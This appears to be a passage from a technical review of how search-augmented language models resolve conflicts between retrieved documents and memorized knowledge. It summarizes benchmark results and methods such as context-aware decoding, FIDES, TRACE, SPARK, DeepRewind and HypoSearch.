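| Model | 2024–2025 facts, closed-book | 2024–2025 facts, with corpus | Older facts, closed-book | Older facts, with corpus |
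|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 86.7 | 61.3 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.5 | 84.0 | 55.9 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 80.3 | 46.0 | 10.8 |

In the first two columns, the new documents largely determined the answers to questions about new facts, repeating the success of 2020. The last two columns add the closed-book control that Lewis and colleagues lacked. GPT-4o could answer 61.3% of the older questions from memory, but it no longer answered most of those correctly when given a corpus of newer facts.

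Nothing in that corpus contradicted the older facts, because a list of the richest people in 2024 has no bearing on who was richest in 2014. For questions about older facts, GPT-4o should have ignored the documents and answered from memory. The scores don't show whether it named someone from the wrong year or declined to answer. The gap was slightly wider when GPT-4o searched repeatedly. It then correctly answered 93.4% of the questions about new facts and 7.2% of those about older ones.

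GPT-4o could still recall older information when prompted. Liu and colleagues built a system that prompts the model to write down relevant events it remembers, then adds them to a timeline with the retrieved facts. With this system, GPT-4o answered 64.0% of the older questions correctly, compared with 6.3% when the recall step was removed. The step lowered accuracy slightly on questions about new facts, from 97.7% to 96.3%. These results fit Jeripity Venkata's finding that a model relies more on its own answer once that answer is in the conversation.

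Fine-tuning on the new facts suppressed less of the old knowledge but taught less of the new. Afterwards, Llama answered 71.2% of the questions about new facts and 35.1% of those about older ones.

GPT-4o also made errors with a complete corpus when the question covered several dates. For questions such as who was the richest person at any point during 2024, it answered 50.5% correctly after one retrieval, compared with 3.2% from memory. The model had almost no relevant memory that could interfere with its answers, so the remaining errors presumably came from finding and combining the entries.

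Newer models with live search still struggle when old and new pages appear together. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with web search. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 34.0% to 64.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 26.4% to 49.3%.

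They then looked for the cause of each failure by the two leading systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the agent hadn't retrieved the necessary evidence, they checked whether its queries or the search engine had caused this. They also reran the model with only the right documents and, if it succeeded, again with the other retrieved documents added. If it then failed, the other documents had presumably misled it. This was the most common problem, ahead of failures to find the evidence.

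Hu and colleagues gave smaller models prepared sets of documents to keep conditions fixed. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with only the right documents and 64.6% when outdated pages were mixed in. Recent pages about a slightly different question lowered accuracy more than outdated pages did. For example, when the question was who has won the most Album of the Year awards, one such page named Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among artists. Accuracy fell to 55.6% with both kinds of distracting page, to 43.1% when unreliable documents were added, and to 34.0% when the web addresses were also hidden.

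The models evidently relied on dates and web addresses to decide what to believe. Swapping the dates between right and wrong documents, with the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web addresses lowered it by 23.6 points. Stripping these details when loading pages into a corpus probably removes information that the model would have used well.

Some of what looks like distraction may also come from the model's memory. An outdated page often contains the same information an outdated model learned in training, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that when passages conflict, models favour the one that agrees with their memory. Hu and colleagues' diagnosis would attribute the error in such a case to the page. Comparing outdated pages that match a model's closed-book answer with outdated pages that don't would show how much of the harm depends on memory.

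Benchmarks of this kind also go out of date. Among the apparent failures that turned out to be errors in the answer key, 76% occurred because the correct answer had changed since the key was written.

### How much of its memory a model keeps

Two of these experiments report a closed-book score and a score with documents that can't supply the right answer. Dividing the second by the first gives a rough estimate of how much of its usable memory a model keeps:

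$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the changed documents}}{\text{closed-book accuracy}}$$

| Documents supplied | Model | Closed-book | With documents | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false | GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 65.5% | 60% | 92% |
| All false | Search-R1 | 32% | About 21% | About 66% |
| All false | AutoRefine | 25% | About 13% | About 52% |
| Newer facts only | Claude 3 Haiku | 55.9% | 27.0% | 48% |
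| Newer facts only | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 10.8% | 24% |
| Newer facts only | GPT-4o | 61.3% | 9.9% | 16% |

The estimate is probably a little high, because a model may sometimes guess correctly when it reads the documents but not when it answers without them. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* kept about 24% by the same measure when they searched a corpus without the supporting evidence.

Knowing the correct answers is not enough for a model to keep them when the documents are changed. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini had similar closed-book scores, but one kept 16% of its correct answers and the other 92%. The models and questions differ, so no single cause can explain the contrast, but the documents probably matter a lot. Documents that contradict one another give a model reason to rely on its memory. If three searches return three different wrong answers, only one document supports each. The newer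 facts in the other experiment were true, consistent and about the same people and organizations as the question, so a model had little reason to doubt them even when they covered the wrong years.

The model's answer followed the corpus most reliably when the model had no conflicting knowledge in memory. This was true of most of the 2024–2025 facts, of the invented names once the model had the right pages, and presumably of many of the false research conclusions. The model answered from memory when it had learned a common fact and could detect that its sources were unreliable.

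The hardest case for someone who edits a corpus lies between these, when the model is confident of one answer and every document supports another. None of these experiments tests this case with an agent that does its own searching. Gu and colleagues' method could be adapted to test it by keeping the real names and changing the facts, so that every relevant page gave Lyon as Ryan Reynolds's birthplace. It would be useful to count how many answers matched the new corpus, how many matched the model's closed-book answer and how many matched neither.

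## Methods that make a model follow its documents

Anyone who corrects a corpus wants the model to follow the correction, even when it is confident of the old answer. Researchers have tried to achieve this by changing the model or how it generates text. Most of these changes apply when the model reads the documents and answers.

### Heads that favour context or memory

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one, and a feed-forward block, where researchers think much of the memorized knowledge is stored. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for where a model combines memorized knowledge with information from the prompt. They gave GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1,200 heads, false sentences such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed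 by a question about the capital.

Jin and colleagues then blocked attention to one part of the text at a time. When the model answered from memory, blocking the false capital in the later layers made the remembered answer more likely, and blocking the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely. The model was apparently copying one answer from the document and recalling the other from the country's name. They called the late heads that mainly recalled answers memory heads, and those that mainly copied them context heads.

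Removing one kind of head should then make the model rely more on the other. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average rate of remembered answers to the capital-city questions from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads instead raised the rate of answers from the document from 50.3% to 88.8%.

A model's memory can also affect its answer by leading it to favor an old page in the context that agrees with what it remembers. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence supporting each competing answer, it chose the answer that agreed with its memory 97.6% of the time, and it seemed to copy that answer from the supporting sentence instead of recalling it. Removing the attention heads that recall facts might help little in that case.

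### Heads that change roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that the labels don't hold across kinds of document. Their test set, ParaConflict, covers six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and company founders. It presents each false claim both as a single sentence and as a fluent passage. They switched off individual heads in Gemma 2B and measured how the probability of the document's answer changed on the capital-city questions. The table shows the four heads whose removal raised that probability most when the document was a single sentence.

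| Layer and head | Change with a single sentence | Change with a fluent passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The same edit to the last two heads made the model follow a single sentence but resist a passage. An edit tuned on short statements would therefore have the opposite of the intended effect on many real web pages.

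Edits can also cancel each other out. Li and colleagues tried to restore the remembered answer, which had a probability of only 0.03 after a fluent false passage. Switching off the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but with ten heads off it was only 0.14. Each head works on the output of earlier layers, so changing an early head can change what a later one does. In a simplified two-layer model they analysed, removing the first head makes the second switch from copying to recalling, so removing the second as well deletes the recalled answer.

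JuICE runs the model twice. The first run is unedited and records the outputs of a few chosen attention heads. The second run adds or subtracts scaled copies of those recordings, so the edits no longer depend on one another. When Gemma was given fluent false passages, JuICE raised its average accuracy at answering from memory from 0.2% to 73.4%, compared with 52.7% for edits made in a single run. With the scaling set to favour the context, the average score on five tests of following the text rose from 45.0% to 66.2%. JuICE can therefore make a model rely more on its memory or more on the document, but somebody has to choose which, and the right choice depends on whether the document is true.

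### Amplifying the effect of the document

Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, leaves the network alone and changes how it picks each word. At every step, a model gives each possible next token a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The method calculates the scores once with the document and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

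$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = (1+\alpha)\, s_{\text{with}} - \alpha\, s_{\text{without}}$$

With α at 0, the model answers normally. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for conflicts between documents and memory.

In one of their examples, the language model LLaMA answered "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, although the document lists wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. "Two" was correct until 2022. The scores below are invented to show how the correction works.

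| Next word | Score without the document | Score with the document | Adjusted score, α = 0.5 | Adjusted score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Three | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.0 |

The document makes "Three" more likely, but not enough to overtake the other word under normal decoding. If these were the only two possible words, "Three" would have a probability of 38% under normal decoding, 68% with α at 0.5 and 88% with α at 1.

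When the documents contained a substituted answer, the method made the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA give that answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. The largest FLAN-T5 model, which was trained to follow instructions, already gave the substituted answer 73.0% of the time, and the method raised this only to 77.1%. With the original documents, the method lowered FLAN-T5's accuracy from 85.5% to 82.5%.

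This kind of drop can happen because the formula further raises the score of any word that scores higher with the document, even when the model would already have answered correctly. Suppose "Paris" is the right answer and scores 4 with or without the document, while "France" scores 1 without the document and 3 with it, only because the document mentions France. With α at 1, "Paris" stays at 4 and "France" rises to 5. The model then gives a wrong answer even though its memory and the document both supported the right one.

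### The cost of a fixed correction

In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off and tried to reduce it. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA2-13B's context fidelity, the rate at which it gave the document's answer, from 69.1% to 78.3% on altered documents, but lowered its overall exact-match score from 33.5% to 30.1%.

That fall is hard to interpret. The study defines context fidelity over only the questions asked with a document, and exact match over all questions, each asked both with and without a document. If that were the only difference, a model with 78.3% context fidelity would have an exact match of at least 39.2%. The two measures must differ in some other way, perhaps in which answer counts as correct.

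A second test gives clearer evidence that context-aware decoding can make answers worse. When the documents were unaltered and supported the right answer, the method lowered exact match by 7 to 8 points and context fidelity by about 2 points for all four models tested. However, the test used an α of 1.5, which is higher than Shi and colleagues recommended and probably made the drops larger.

FIDES uses the same formula but sets α separately for each token. It combines three measurements:

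- how much the document changes the probabilities of the next token
- how much it changes the model's internal state
- how much the model's prediction shifts between its middle and final layers

A word like "the" should score low on these and get a small correction, while a disputed name or number should get a large one. With LLaMA2-13B, FIDES raised context fidelity to 84.8% and exact match to 44.5%. It also outperformed normal decoding on the unaltered documents, with an average α of about 0.5.

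Both methods roughly double the time needed to generate each word, since the model has to process everything twice. They also need the scores for every possible next word, so developers usually can't use these methods on a commercial model through its ordinary interface.

### Obeying a false document

The tests that show these gains count following a false document as success. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the question is which element has atomic number 1 and the altered document gives helium, so the faithful answer is "Helium". They state that FIDES can follow wrong or malicious evidence because it doesn't check whether a document is true.

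Whether it is acceptable for a model to always follow its documents depends on who controls the corpus. A hospital that has approved every page in its library may prefer a model that does, but on the open web the same model would repeat whatever anyone had published.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, give figures from which one can estimate how good the documents need to be. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 32% of their single-step questions correctly. With correct documents it answered 74.4%, and with wrong ones 11.3%. If a share *r* of the documents is correct, supplying them helps when:

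$$74.4\,r + 11.3\,(1-r) > 32$$

This holds when *r* is above about one-third. Most collections are well above that on average, but the average doesn't help a user whose question matches a false page. A model that could tell true pages from false ones would get most of the 74.4% without falling to 11.3%.

### Training a model to choose

Huang and colleagues' method, TRACE, tries to teach that distinction. It collects training examples by having models argue:

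1. The model answers a question without documents, which gives an idea of what it remembers.
2. It answers again with documents, and a larger model criticizes the answer. This can go on for up to five rounds, until a third model ends the debate.
3. The researchers label each question by which source supports the correct answer: memory, the documents or both. They drop questions where neither does.
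4. They fine-tune the model to make correct answers more likely and the wrong answers from the debate less likely.

The debate takes place only during training, so the finished model answers at normal speed. The table shows exact-match accuracy on single-step questions. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training on the correct answers alone.

| Model and method | Correct documents | Wrong documents |
|---|---|---|
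| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 74.4% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TRACE | 86.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 76.4% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.8% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE | 91.9% | 44.9% |

TRACE improved both columns, so a model can make better use of good documents without becoming more likely to accept wrong ones. With wrong documents, both trained models did slightly better than their untrained versions did with no documents (32.3% and 42.7%). Ignoring the wrong documents could at best have matched those scores, so the training must have helped in some other way too. Testing the trained models without documents would show how much.

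Part of TRACE's gain comes from getting models to finish their answers, which has little to do with choosing a source. Fine-tuned models sometimes stopped too early, answering "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States", which counts as wrong under exact match. TRACE penalizes stopping early and gives extra weight to the end of each answer. Removing these lowered Qwen's average over six tests from 65.5% to 61.4%, while removing the debate lowered it to 62.8%.

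*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small control to each feed-forward block. The control multiplies the block's output by a number between 0 and 2 that depends on the text so far, so it can weaken or strengthen the influence of the model's memory. Reinforcement learning trains the controls on a roughly even mix of questions where the document is right and memory is wrong, and questions where the reverse is true.

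On six reading tests, SPARK raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 56.0 to 67.0, slightly above the 65.5 from ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B improved only from 75.1 to 75.9. The smaller model's score on a general knowledge exam fell by 1.2 points after SPARK, compared with 5.1 after fine-tuning the whole model.

Neither TRACE nor SPARK solves the problem of telling a false document from a true report of a recent change. Both learn from questions whose answers the researchers know, but a deployed model needs other clues, such as the dates and web addresses that models relied on in Hu and colleagues' tests.

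Other training can also change how often a model answers from memory rather than from its documents. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, further training after pretraining lowered the rate of remembered answers by 12.7 points on average for Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points for the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3. A corpus owner who switches models may therefore find that the new one treats the same documents quite differently.

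### Delaying an agent's conclusions

All these methods take the documents as given, but an agent's early conclusions affect which documents it looks for next. *DeepRewind* adds a checkpoint before an agent accepts a conclusion. It keeps a graph of the agent's sources, claims, hypotheses and plans, with links showing which depend on which. When the agent is about to accept a claim, GPT-4o predicts how the graph would change, and the system calculates a risk:

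$$\text{risk} = \frac{\kappa + \lambda + \gamma}{3}\,(1 - TC)$$

Here *κ* is how far the claim would narrow the remaining hypotheses, *λ* is the share of the evidence so far that contradicts it, and *γ* is how much work the agent would have to redo if the claim proved wrong. *TC* is the estimated chance that later research would expose the mistake. All four range from 0 to 1. The system blocks the claim if the risk is above 0.35 or if the evidence is closely divided. The agent can then keep looking.

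If strong contrary evidence turns up after the agent has accepted a claim, the system withdraws the claim and marks any dependent plans and draft text as outdated. It keeps findings that have independent support.

The researchers added this system to Open Deep Research, an open-source agent, and tested it on two sets of 100 research tasks. Recall, the share of expected findings that appeared in the final report, rose by an average of 3.6 points across four models. They also gave GPT-4o different starting beliefs. In one condition, it began with a single proposition about the task. In the others, it ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and began with the most or least plausible one. A commitment counts as premature if evidence collected later in the same run overturns it.

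| Starting belief | Premature commitments, original agent | Premature commitments, DeepRewind | Recall on DRBench, original agent | Recall on DRBench, DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single proposition | 31.7% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Most plausible of five | 24.0% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| Least plausible of five | 46.4% | 20.2% | 12.9% | 17.9% |

The agent with DeepRewind made fewer premature commitments with the worst starting belief than the original agent did with the best one. Most of the reduction came from blocking claims in advance. When the agent started from the single proposition, its rate of premature commitments was 14.5% with blocking alone and 31.2% with withdrawal alone.

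However, the measure misses a mistaken belief if the agent never finds evidence against it. Suppose an agent is about to accept that Anna Lindqvist still runs Brackwell Ferries, and its query has returned only old reports. Nothing it has read contradicts the claim, so *λ* is 0. If *κ* is 0.9, *γ* is 0.6 and *TC* is 0.5, the risk is 0.25 and the system lets the claim through. If no later search finds the announcement about Omar Haddad, the claim never counts as premature. DeepRewind doesn't change how the agent searches, so it depends on the agent finding the contrary evidence some other way.

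### Searching in several directions

HypoSearch, the method in *Explore Before Committing*, changes how the model searches. It first judges whether a question has an obvious next step or several plausible directions. If there are several, it writes up to five hypotheses and starts a separate search for each, with a limited budget. The searches don't share results, so a hypothesis that looks promising early can't stop the others from being explored. Each search reports the evidence for and against its hypothesis and what remains uncertain. HypoSearch then compares the reports and either answers the question or writes new hypotheses for another round.

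On a small subset of BrowseComp, Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy rose from 46.7% with one ordinary search to 60.0% with HypoSearch. Much of that gain seems to come from searching more, because running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer gave 58.3%. The published scores all fit a test of 60 questions, which would make HypoSearch's lead over this simpler method one question. HypoSearch was also ahead for the other two models and on the other three benchmarks, usually by a few points or less.

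With Kimi K2.5, HypoSearch made about 133 tool calls per question, compared with about 205 for five independent full searches. A single search made about 42 on the BrowseComp subset.

All five hypotheses come from the same model, so they can all miss the same possibility. With fewer hypotheses, HypoSearch sometimes did worse than voting among the same number of ordinary searches, which suggests that the right direction was missing from the list. The method also depends on identifying which questions are open. The salary question about Brackwell Ferries looks like a simple lookup, so it might get only one search.

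### Steps that none of the methods reach

The table sets these methods against the six steps of an agent's search.

| Step | Methods that act on it directly |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | None |
| Writing the query | HypoSearch |
| Ranking the documents | None |
| Choosing which pages to open | None |
| Weighing documents against memory | Head removal, JuICE, context-aware decoding, FIDES, TRACE, SPARK, DeepRewind, HypoSearch |
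| Stopping or searching again | HypoSearch |

DeepRewind directly affects what the agent accepts from the evidence it already has. It can also affect later queries and the decision to stop, because a blocked claim leaves the question open.

Many of the methods fall in one row partly because of how researchers test them. The decoding and training experiments supply the documents, so they skip the first four steps. Other remedies affect some of those steps. Telling an agent to seek counter-evidence can change its queries, and giving it the decisive passage directly avoids the problem of unopened pages. Neither corrects the retriever's search-by-answer bias.

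Making a model follow its documents more closely can worsen the effects of a failure at an earlier step. If the retriever returns only the old reports on Brackwell Ferries, context-aware decoding will give more weight to whatever they contain. A model trained on more recent information might have learned about Haddad, but the method would push its answer back towards Lindqvist.
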